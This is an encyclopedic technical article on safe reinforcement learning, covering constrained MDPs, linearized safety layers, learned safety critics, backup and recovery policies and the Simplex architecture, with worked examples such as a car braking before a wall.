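# Safety layers, learned safety critics and recovery policies in reinforcement learning

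## What it means to correct a learning agent's actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the result. Developers have used it for video games, robots and the cooling of data centres. On a physical machine, some trials do damage, such as when a walking robot falls, a plant overheats or a vehicle hits an obstacle. Researchers have therefore built mechanisms that intervene in the agent's choices while it learns and after it goes into service. Most of them change or replace a dangerous action before the machine carries it out. Others leave the action alone and alter the score the agent learns from. Most of the work has been in simulated control tasks and robotics.

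### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a car, its position and speed), takes an action and receives a single number called the reward. The surroundings then move to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which makes this a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

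The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it must sometimes accept a poor reward now for better ones later. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a 2005 article by Geibel and Wysotzki, lays out the standard formulation in full. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its value. The function Q(s, a) gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with the correct Q for the best possible policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

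To learn Q, the agent relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning uses this equation as a training rule. After each step, it computes the right-hand side from the observed reward and next state, then moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward that target. The target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping, so information about a distant event travels backwards through the estimates one step at a time.

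When a neural network represents Q, training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the target. As *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes, the agent usually stores past steps (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so each step can be used in many updates. A buffer of limited size discards its oldest steps.

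### Rewards with a separate limit

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a reward and a separate cost that measures damage. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose cost stays under a limit.

The limit can take several forms, with different guarantees. Many algorithms limit the total cost of an episode on average, so a policy can meet the constraint and still crash occasionally. Geibel and Wysotzki require that the probability of ever reaching an error state from each state of interest not exceed a threshold the user chooses. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set a stricter condition, with data-centre cooling and robots in mind. They define safety signals, observable quantities such as a temperature or a distance, and require each signal to stay within its bound in every state the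 agent visits, during and after training.

### A car that can no longer stop

A car 10 m from a wall is moving toward it at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². A car at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which here is 100/8 = 12.5 m. A test of the car's current position alone would find it safe, but even with full braking from this moment, it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. Braking could have prevented the collision only if it had begun at least 2.5 m, or a quarter of a second, earlier.

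Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues named such situations in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a state supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that damage will never follow. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action would cause damage or lead to a supercritical state. In a safe state, no available action would do either. The car at 10 m is in a supercritical state, so a safety mechanism is useful only if it acts before the car gets there.

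The mechanism must judge actions as well as states. Suppose the same car is 18 m from the wall and the agent chooses an action every half second. If the car coasts, it will be 13 m away at 10 m/s and can still stop with half a metre to spare. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it will be 12.75 m away at 11 m/s and will need 15.1 m to stop. A mechanism that allows the acceleration and checks again half a second later cannot prevent the crash. Which actions are safe also depends on the physics. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 16.7 m to stop, so coasting from 18 m is also a mistake. Every mechanism needs information about the consequences of actions, and the main designs differ mostly in where that information comes from.

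### Why a large penalty does not suffice

The simplest remedy would be to subtract a large number, say 100, from the reward whenever the car hits the wall, without changing the learning algorithm. A trained agent would then avoid the wall in most cases. Dalal and colleagues argue that, however carefully the designer shapes the reward, the agent must first violate the constraint enough times for the penalty to spread through its value estimates.

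Suppose the agent driving the car can brake, coast or accelerate, and keeps its value estimates in a table, all starting at zero. The first crash lowers only the entry for the action taken in the last state before impact. The penalty reaches the preceding state only through the maximum over the last state's three actions, which stays at zero until the agent has tried all three. Each trial ends in a crash, because no action in that state can prevent one. The process must then repeat for each earlier state until lower values reach the states 12.5 m or more from the wall, where a different action would have helped. Replaying stored crashes lets the agent learn more from each one but adds no data on actions it never took. A neural network generalizes between similar states, so it may need fewer crashes than a table would, but it still needs some.

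Another objection, from Geibel and Wysotzki, is that a penalty of a given size does not fix any particular level of risk, so a designer who can accept a 1% chance of failure has no direct way to specify that level. In a chemical plant where the return represents yield, they also consider it inappropriate to count an explosion that may kill people as a negative amount in that return. Lipton and colleagues found that deep Q-learning agents can forget what the penalty taught them once the crashes have left the replay buffer.

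Penalties are still an option for an agent that trains entirely in a simulator, where crashes waste only computing time. The objections to them matter when violations during training do real harm, or when the finished policy must respect a stated limit.

### Propose, judge, replace

In most of the alternatives, the task policy, which is trained to maximise the task's reward, proposes an action, and a second component evaluates it by its likely consequences. If the evaluation is unfavourable, either a third component replaces the action or a penalty is added to the learning target. The executed action can therefore differ from the proposed action, so it helps to distinguish the two.

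A safety layer uses a learned model to predict how a safety signal will change over the next step, and replaces an action with the nearest one predicted to satisfy the constraint. The signal must be measurable by a sensor, and the model must be trained on logged data, which Dalal and colleagues collected with random actions. Since the model looks only one step ahead, the method suits systems in which adjusting the action for one or a few steps is enough to avoid a violation, and the designer has to set the bound with some slack to allow for inertia. For the car, a one-step prediction of the distance with a bound at zero would not trigger a correction at 10 m, because the car is still 9 m from the wall a tenth of a second later. The bound would have to lie beyond 12.5 m, or the signal would have to be the distance minus the stopping distance.

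Where consequences unfold over many steps, a safety critic can replace the model. The critic is a learned function, similar to Q, that estimates how likely a state and action are to lead to a violation later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one and reject proposed actions whose score exceeds a risk threshold. The designer only has to provide a signal that a failure has occurred, not specify what makes a state dangerous. But the critic needs examples of failures, which have to come from settings where failure is tolerable. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a session with a human present, or existing accident records. After rejecting an action, the system can pick another from the task policy or hand control to a recovery policy that has learned to steer back to safer states.

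Engineers who already have a controller they trust can use it as a backup policy. The system may then execute a proposed action only if the backup could still keep it safe afterward. For the car, the backup is full braking, so the system may execute any action that leaves the distance at or above v²/8. This design offers the strongest assurance of the group, provided that the controller exists and someone can work out the set of states it can handle. If that set is small, the system is overcautious. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the set.

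Intrinsic fear, a method by Lipton and colleagues, changes the agent's training target and does not replace its actions. A learned model predicts whether a catastrophe is near, and the training algorithm subtracts a multiple of that prediction from the Q-learning target. This method requires the least from the designer, who only has to label a catastrophe after it has happened; the method then marks the preceding steps as dangerous. However, the labels come from the agent's own catastrophes, and no component blocks a bad action when the agent chooses it. The method can also warn too late if it marks too few steps. If a car coasts into a wall at 10 m/s and the agent acts ten times a second, each step covers one metre, so the last ten states before the crash all lie within 10 m of the wall. A model that learned only from those ten would raise the alarm where braking no longer helps. In their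 experiments, Lipton and colleagues found that when too few steps were marked, the fear model flagged only states from which catastrophe was already inevitable, and it did not seem to help.

### Origins in control engineering and early reinforcement learning

Pairing a capable but unverified controller with a trusted one predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade a running plant's software without risking that an error in the new version would bring the plant down. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. They defined the safety margin as the distance from the operational states to a mishap.

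Lui Sha later explained the principle with a sorting program in a 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In his example, engineers can prove a slow sorting routine correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still run the fast routine, check in a single pass whether its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. A control system needs a somewhat different check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. It is enough to establish that the command will leave the system in a state that the simple controller can stabilize. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on control laws that had by then been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years.

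The stopping-distance problem applies to the rule for switching between the two controllers. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, seminar slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same title, Foo compares switching at the limit of the permitted states to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Simplex switches earlier, at the edge of a recovery region. The simple controller can take over from any state in this region, keep the system within the limits and return it to its target. For systems with suitable dynamics, engineers can compute the region as the largest ellipsoid within the limits that the system, once inside, never leaves under the simple controller. Where no precise model exists, as is common in chemical processing, they may have to map the region by experiment.

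The architecture is still used, with learned controllers in the fast, unverified role. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, treat an AI-enabled primary controller as typical and criticize existing methods for designing the backup for setting no real-time deadline by which it must have corrected the system's course.

Geibel and Wysotzki proposed learning the risk itself, which they defined as the probability that a policy ever enters an error state. They observed that this risk is a value function. If the agent receives a signal of 1 when an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted sum of the signals equals the probability of failure, and a Q-learning-style update can estimate it. Their algorithm maximizes ξ × return − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which yields the most cautious policy,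 and raises ξ until the risk in some state passes the threshold. When return and risk share one discount factor, this objective is equivalent to an ordinary reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for each failure, so the method can be read as a search for the right penalty, with a separate risk estimate to check it against.

They tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, where each move went astray with probability 0.21 and the risk threshold was 0.13. The policy that ignored risk achieved an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the threshold in two squares. The most cautious policy stayed under the threshold in every square outside the error states, and its value was only slightly lower, at 0.442. The algorithm settled on a policy between the two that also stayed under the threshold. The agent learned by running into the error states, which is acceptable on a grid and in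 their larger test, a simulated feed tank for a distillation column.

Hans and colleagues, who worked at Siemens on industrial plants, wanted to prevent such failures during exploration. They combined a learned safety function with a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then let the backup policy take over, so the estimate depends on what the backup policy can do. They tested the method on a simplified gas turbine with two variables, the fuel level and a damaging vibration in the combustion chamber that they call humming. Any reward below −1 counted as damage. Under the published equations, the turbine can earn a high reward when damage is already unavoidable. For example, a turbine at fuel level 0.9 and humming 3 has just earned a reward of about 2.9, out of a possible 4. If the controller then cuts fuel as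 fast as it can, the next three rewards are about 1.9, 0 and −3.6, and no other sequence of actions avoids damage by the third step.

In both experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without any damaging transitions and collected enough data to learn optimal or near-optimal policies. One experiment used a hand-written backup policy, and the other used a policy learned from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. The learned backup policy was less safe than it could have been, so the safety function rejected actions unnecessarily early and the agent explored a smaller area.

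## Correcting an action with a linearized safety layer

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues can find the nearest acceptable action in three lines of code because its learned model has a very restricted form.

### A model that is linear in the action

Let c(s) be the value of a safety signal in state s, and let C be its upper limit. (A lower limit, such as a minimum distance, becomes an upper limit once the sign is reversed.) Dalal and colleagues approximate the signal in the next state s′ as

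c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here a is the action, a list of numbers such as the thrusts of two engines, and g(s) is a list of the same length that gives how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action. If g(s) = (0.2, 0.1), adding 1 to the first component raises the next reading by 0.2. A neural network computes g from the state, so the sensitivities can vary with the state in a complicated way. In any one state, though, the signal changes linearly with the action.

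The training data are single steps, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared gap between the predicted and observed readings. Because each step is a separate example, the data can come from any mixture of human operators and old control software. Dalal and colleagues collected their data by running 1,000 episodes per task, each starting from a random position, with a random action at every step. A network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough for all tasks. Training g further alongside the policy brought no benefit.

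They also tried holding one random action for a whole episode. This improved the network's regression accuracy, but the safety layer performed worse. A likely reason is that when the action is constant, it can be inferred from the state, for instance from the velocity, so the network can predict well without isolating the effect of changing the action. The safety layer depends on that effect, so low prediction error on logged data is a poor test of whether the layer will work.

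### The smallest correction

Let μ be the proposed action. The layer finds the action a that minimizes ½‖a − μ‖², half the squared distance to the proposal, subject to c(s) + g(s) · a ≤ C for every signal. This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. It has a unique solution whenever at least one action meets all the constraints.

With one signal, the solution needs no search. If the proposed action already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, one adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

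½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + g · a − C)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg, so the action moves directly against the sensitivities, the direction in which the predicted signal falls fastest. Putting this into the condition c + g · a = C and solving for λ gives

λ = (c + g · μ − C) / (g · g)

with λ = 0 if the numerator is negative.

Suppose the signal stands at 0.85 with a limit of 0.90, the sensitivities are (0.2, 0.1), and the task policy proposes (1, 0.5). The predicted next reading is 0.85 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.10, which is 0.20 over the limit. Since g · g = 0.05, the multiplier is 4. The corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 4 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.1), and its predicted reading is 0.85 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.90. A corrected action's predicted reading always equals the limit, so the true reading will exceed the limit if the signal responds slightly more strongly than the linear model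 predicts. Besides inertia, this is another reason to set C below the level that does damage.

When there are several signals, Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each and apply only the correction with the largest one. They assume that at most one constraint is active, meaning that the best action sits on at most one limit. This is reasonable for an agent in a room, which is usually close to one wall at a time, but it can fail in a corner. Suppose two coordinates are both at 0.85 with limits of 0.90, each responds only to its own action component with sensitivity 0.1, and the proposed action is (1, 1). Both multipliers are 5. Correcting for the first coordinate alone gives (0.5, 1), which still moves the second to 0.95, whereas the full quadratic program gives (0.5, 0.5). Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their own tasks, but for tasks where corners matter they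 suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal.

The formula also needs a slightly stronger condition than the published one. For example, two signals might depend on the same action component with sensitivities 0.1 and 0.2, and a proposed action might put them 0.03 and 0.10 over their limits. The multipliers are 3 and 2.5, so the formula corrects for the first signal and lowers the component by 0.3, which leaves the second signal 0.04 over its limit. Lowering the component by 0.5 would satisfy both limits with only the second one active, a case the published assumption allows. The formula is reliable when the proposed action breaks only one predicted limit and the correction does not break another.

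### When the actuators cannot deliver the correction

The quadratic program puts no limits on the action itself. Suppose the signal has reached 0.95 and the sensitivities are (0.02, 0.01). With the same proposal of (1, 0.5), the multiplier is 0.075 / 0.0005 = 150 and the corrected action is (−2, −1). If the actuators accept only values between −1 and 1, the machine executes (−1, −1), and the reading falls to 0.92, still over the limit. No permitted action lowers it further in that step, so the correction needed to start earlier.

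Clipping the corrected action to the permitted range can also break the safety limit when another permitted action would meet it. With the signal at 0.92, the same sensitivities and a proposal of (0, 1), the formula gives (−1.2, 0.4). Clipping changes this to (−1, 0.4), for which the model predicts 0.904, above the limit of 0.9. The action (−1, 0) would have met the limit exactly. A solver that includes the actuator range among its constraints finds that action, but the solution no longer has a closed form.

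### Four tasks without a counted violation

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent sets the velocity of a ball and must keep it near a moving target, on a line or in a cube. In the other two, it controls a spaceship's thrusters and must reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode. The agent learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose continuous actions and another to estimate their value.

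With the layer, there were no violations in 10 runs of each task with different random seeds. Learning was also faster. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG found a workable policy only with the layer, because without it most episodes ended at a wall before the ship found the target.

The zero covers only violations in the evaluation episodes, one of which followed each training episode. A violation meant leaving the outer region, but the layer worked to a tighter limit. It began correcting 0.1 from the edge of a region one unit wide in the ball tasks, and 0.05 from the wall in the spaceship tasks, so it could overshoot its own limit without adding to the count. The count also excludes the 1,000 pretraining episodes, in which the agent took random actions and nothing stopped it from crossing a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare such a crossing to an industrial plant handing control to a conservative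 backup, which keeps the recorded data within operating limits, but this applies only to plants that have such a backup.

### Compared with a penalty near the boundary

As an alternative, they tested reward shaping, penalizing the agent whenever it came within a set margin of a boundary. They tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23. With every margin, a substantial share of episodes still ended in violations, and the best margin varied between tasks without a pattern. The penalty improved learning somewhat on the ball tasks but worsened it on the spaceship tasks, producing strongly negative returns.

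The comparison is uneven because the safety layer had 1,000 episodes of prior data about the boundaries, while the penalized agent started with none. The size of the penalty was also fixed, at −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) had varied the size for a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of −20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, since a collision only started a new episode. At −1,000 it collided less but stayed near its starting pose and did not reach for distant targets. Penalties of −100 and −200 led to similar rewards, but −200 halved the collisions. Tuning the penalty can therefore help considerably, but the search itself causes collisions, and even the better settings did not prevent them during learning.

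### Momentum and the missing constant

The linear model has no term for changes that occur without an action, so when a = 0 it predicts that the signal will stay the same. This is nearly right for the ball, because the action is its velocity, but a spaceship keeps drifting with its engines off. The model predicts an unchanged distance to the wall whatever the ship's speed, so a coasting ship triggers no correction until it has crossed the tightened limit. The gap between that limit and the wall then has to cover the whole stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed, as with the braking car. A gap of 0.05 was enough in these two tasks, but a faster or heavier craft would need a larger one.

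Controlling an object by force also makes the sensitivities small. Over a step of length t, a constant acceleration a moves the object an extra ½at², or 0.005 per unit of acceleration when the step is a tenth of a second. Dividing by small sensitivities produces large corrections, as in the example where the formula gave (−2, −1). Dalal and colleagues say that the aim may be unattainable where actions have long-term effects.

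### A disagreement about safety during training

Dalal and colleagues (2018) claim zero violations throughout learning, but *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists their method among those that are unsafe during training and produce a safe policy only at the end. The paper repeats this criticism in its review of related work but does not test the method. It compares its own approach with constrained policy optimization, unconstrained learning with and without a penalty, and an ensemble of critics.

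The criticism is wrong about the algorithm itself, since the layer corrects actions from the first step of policy training. It is partly right about the pretraining stage, where an agent without logs must act at random and unprotected. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also assume less information, only a yes-or-no signal that a failure has occurred, and they acknowledge that an agent learning online from such a signal has to fail a few times.

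In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) extended the layer to three agents that share a plane and must not collide, with a pretrained network of the same modest size for each of six constraints. When the agents started from safe positions and faced no disturbances, there were no collisions in testing or during training itself. This supports Dalal and colleagues for tasks of this kind, although collisions did occur under harsher conditions.

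### Several limits at once

When agents constrain one another, several limits are usually active at once, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues replaced the closed-form solution with a numerical solver. In separate runs, they started agents in unsafe positions or pushed them at random after every step. At some point in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of those with random pushes, the solver found no action that met all the constraints, so the plain layer could not intervene.

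They fix this by softening the constraints. Each limit C becomes C + ε, with ε non-negative, and each unit of ε adds a penalty of ρ to the objective. If ρ is larger than the largest multiplier of the original problem, the softened problem has the same solution whenever the original has one. When the original has no solution, the solver exceeds the limits by as little as it can. For the case of (−2, −1), with the actuator range added as a constraint and ρ set to their value of 1,000, the solver returns (−1, −1) with ε = 0.02.

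Over 8,000 training episodes with disturbances, the unconstrained agents collided about 195,000 times, those with the hard layer 112,000 times and those with the soft layer 3,900 times. With unsafe starts, the totals were about 174,000, 27,000 and 4,000. The soft layer lowered the reward with unsafe starts, to −136 from −94 without any layer, but did not lower it with disturbances. Some of the remaining collisions may occur because the algorithm adds exploration noise after the correction, so the executed action differs slightly from the solver's output.

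A few months before the linearized layer appeared, Pham and colleagues handled many constraints differently. They wrote the constraints by hand from the robot's known mechanics and solved the full quadratic program at every step. For a six-joint industrial arm, this meant 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque, and 20 on collisions. The layer checks one step at a time, but its collision rule slows the arm well before contact. Once part of the arm comes within an outer distance of an obstacle, the maximum approach speed falls linearly, reaching zero at an inner distance. Any closer, and the arm must back away. With illustrative distances of 20 cm and 5 cm and a top approach speed of 0.3 m/s, the arm could approach at no more than 0.15 m/s from 12.5 cm.

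In simulation, the corrected arm never collided in 7,000 training episodes. Pham and colleagues then trained a simplified version of the task on the real robot, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm did not touch it in six hours. Solving the program added 4 ms to a step of about 60 ms. Dalal and colleagues objected to the computation the solver requires and to the expert knowledge it demands. The second objection is more serious, because a designer who cannot write the equations cannot use the method. Even with correct equations, the method needs the obstacle's position, which was measured here by a camera tracking markers attached to the obstacle.

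### Harder tasks and iterative corrections

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared the linearized layer with their own unrolling safety layer on six tasks. The unrolling layer replaces the one-step model with a learned estimate of discounted future cost and corrects the action in small steps. At each step it computes the slope of the estimate with respect to the action and moves the action in the direction that lowers the estimate, scaled so that the component with the steepest slope changes by 0.05. It stops when the estimate falls below the threshold or after 20 steps.

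In the earlier straight-line example, each step would change the action by (−0.05, −0.025) and the predicted reading by −0.0125. After 16 steps the action would reach (0.2, 0.1), the same answer as the closed form. Taking steps helps when the estimate is curved, because the method recomputes the slope as it goes. However, the method may stop at a poor solution or run out of steps.

The percentages below are the shares of steps that broke the constraint once training had finished, averaged over five seeds.

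| Task | No safety mechanism | Linearized layer | Unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 0.63 |
| Cart-pole with a limit on rotation speed | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.40 | 18.79 | 0.17 |
| Arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Simulated driving | 3.81 | 2.59 | 0.85 |

On the sixth task, a point moving among hazards, the linearized layer made almost no difference (5.17% against 5.41%). The quadrotor row may be unreliable, because another table in the same paper lists 24.20% and 0.09% instead of 48.40% and 0.17%. The linearized layer did even worse during training. On the quadrotor task, the agent broke the constraint on 39.4% of steps with the layer, against 42.2% with no safety mechanism. On the arm task, it broke the constraint slightly more often with the layer than with no safety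 mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear approximation and the limits of correcting only one step ahead. Their cost signal may also have contributed. They gave every method a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, to avoid tailoring signals to each task. Dalal's layer relies on a quantity that changes smoothly as the system approaches the limit, and a signal that stays at 0 until the violation gives the linear model very little to extrapolate from. An earlier paper on the same software, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), describes a further change to Dalal's method. It trains the linear model together with the policy, because the policy might visit states unlike those in a fixed log. The results show that the layer does badly on these tasks when given only a failure signal, but not how it would have done with a distance or a speed.

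The unrolling layer's results also depend on how the task policy is trained. Zhang and colleagues penalize predicted cost during training, so that the policy's proposals are nearly acceptable before correction. On the speed-limit task, violations occurred on 5.05% of steps with the penalty alone, 38.87% with the correction alone, and 0.63% with both. Without the penalty, the proposals were too far from any safe action for small corrective steps to reach one. Computing an action took about five times as long as with the policy alone, compared with 1.6 times for the linearized layer, but still allowed 400 decisions a second.

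### Layers from 2026

Recent designs still make the smallest correction but change the model or the solver. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) returns to known physics for a simulated quadrotor. Its layer corrects three torques under five constraints. Four of them limit the tilt to 60°, and the fifth requires an energy-like measure of tilt error and rotation to keep shrinking. With three torques, at most three independent constraints can be active together, so the solver tries all 26 possible combinations and keeps the best valid answer. Dalal and colleagues had mentioned this option for small problems, and on current hardware it runs across thousands of simulated quadrotors in parallel.

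Solving the constraints together turned out to matter. A version that applied them one after another reduced the torque toward zero when the tracking error was large, which is when the quadrotor needed the most torque, and it reached a tilt of 175°. The joint solver produced no violations on the training trajectory. When the quadrotor started far from its path, however, its roll reached 99.9°, even though Cesareo and colleagues report that the solver found a valid answer at every step of every test. An answer can satisfy the predicted constraint and still fail on the machine. The program sets no bounds on torque, and the sensitivity of the tilt to torque shrinks with the square of the time step, so the solver may have been asking for more than the motors could give. (The paper's counts of violating episodes exceed the 200 episodes it says it ran, so the maximum angles are the safer figures.)

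Other work predicts further ahead. For two-legged walking, *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) predicts from one footfall to the next, which is long enough for a fall to develop, instead of from one control tick to the next. In its simplified walking model, the state at the next footfall is linear in where the foot lands, plus a constant. Because the action is a single number, the correction moves it to the nearest permitted value, even when an energy limit splits the permitted range in two. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the next reading with a learned score for whether the system will stay safe over a chosen number of time steps, and requires the score to clear a safety margin.

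*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the quadratic program but learns its coefficients by reinforcement learning, so the designer needs no explicit model of the system. The solver's iterations are written out as layers of a network. Because the filter retains the program's structure, an engineer can check a mathematical condition sufficient for the filter to keep the system safe indefinitely. The condition does not yet cover uncertainty about the system, and the filter has so far been tested on benchmark tasks.

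## Training a critic to predict the probability of a future violation

A classifier that learns to mark actions as safe or unsafe based only on the next state has the same weakness as a one-step model. Even if it were perfect, it would assign zero risk to coasting toward the wall until the step before impact. A safety critic learns from the same yes-or-no labels, but its training also raises the estimated risk of the earlier actions that led to each failure.

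### The Bellman equation for risk

Let c be 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · the average of Q(s′, a′)

The average is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy would choose there. In a violating state, the second term is zero and the score is 1. In any other state, the score is the discounted average of the scores one step later. Suppose γ = 1 and an action leads straight to a violation half the time, and otherwise to a state from which the policy goes on to a violation 20% of the time. The action's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the probability of ever reaching a violation. Ordinary Q-learning would use the best next action instead of averaging over the policy's own choices, but the risk critic has to predict what the agent will do.

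The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation. Without it, the critic would count every violation, and one episode with 20 violations would weigh as much as 20 episodes with one each. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, show how a limit on the count relates to a limit on the chance of any violation. Keeping the average count at or below 0.05 per episode guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation, since each such episode adds at least one to the count. But a policy can keep the chance of a violation below 5% and still exceed the limit on the count. For example, a policy that enters the forbidden region in 1% of episodes and stays there for ten steps averages 0.1 violations per episode.

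When a neural network represents the critic, training reduces the squared error

( Q(s, a) − [ c + (1 − c) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′) ] )²

Here Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic, so an update to the critic does not immediately change its training target. If γ = 0.9 and the copy's estimate for the next state and action is 0.5, the target for a safe state is 0.45, and training raises a current estimate of 0.2 toward 0.45.

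Some designers deliberately bias this loss. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds an ℓ2 penalty to keep the critic from overestimating future risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead train their critic to overestimate it, which is the safer error when the critic decides which actions the agent may take.

### What the discount does to the score

If the policy is certain to fail in exactly k steps, the critic's score is γᵏ. With γ = 0.9 and a risk threshold of 0.3, the score first exceeds the threshold 11 steps before the failure, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31 and 0.9¹² about 0.28. With γ = 0.5, it does so only one step before. An 11-step warning is too late for a car that coasts towards a wall at one metre per step and needs 12.5 m to stop. To reject coasting at 13 m, where braking still works, the threshold has to be below 0.9¹³, or about 0.25.

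A shorter horizon can suit machines where danger develops quickly. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that work in contact with objects, gives the risk critic its own discount factor on the grounds that risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does.

The discount also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. With γ = 0.9, a score of about 0.3 can mean a certain failure 11 steps away or a one-in-three chance of failing on the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues use γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default, which gives six steps' warning of a certain failure. This threshold does not limit the overall chance of failure to 10%. If a policy has a 1% chance of failing at every step, its score satisfies Q = 0.7 × (0.01 + 0.99 Q), so Q is about 0.023, well under the threshold. Yet over 500 steps, the length of an episode in their quadruped task, the policy fails more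 than 99% of the time.

A critic can drop the discount and use a fixed number of steps, so that its score is the probability of failing within that horizon. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining and trains each on the estimate for one step fewer. The designer has to choose a horizon long enough for every danger to appear within it, and a longer horizon requires more estimates.

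### Whose future the critic predicts

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the designer must decide which policy supplies a′. One option is the task policy with no filter, but Srinivasan and colleagues warn that this makes the critic too pessimistic, so it blocks actions that would be harmless with the filter in place. For the car 18 m from the wall, coasting for half a second is safe if the agent then brakes. But if much of the training data comes from an early policy that acted at random, coasting was often followed by acceleration and a crash, so the critic scores it as dangerous.

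A critic can instead score each action as if a backup policy took over immediately afterwards. This permits many more actions, but the backup doesn't take over if the filter accepts the next proposal as well. Suppose every proposed action carries a 1% chance of immediate failure and the backup would be safe from then on. Each action just meets a 1% limit, but after 100 of them the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its own filter, which uses only the current state and so ignores the risk the agent has already taken.

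The filtered policy is the one the agent follows, including overrides. If a critic of this policy is correct and undiscounted, its score for the first action is the failure probability of the whole episode. A first action that scores below 1% therefore keeps the total below 1%, with later steps already included. However, the filter depends on the critic and the critic's target depends on the filter, so both have to change whenever the task policy does. In their criticism of Recovery RL, a method that hands control to a learned recovery policy, Goodall and Belardinelli also object that such a critic can intervene more than necessary.

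Goodall and Belardinelli's filter uses a critic of the backup policy and divides the permitted risk among the steps. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, an even split allows each action a risk of 0.01%. The 1% bound then holds for any task policy, but they acknowledge that an even split is usually too cautious. They prefer a running budget that is reduced only by the immediate risk of each action, because deducting the full predicted risk would count future risk twice.

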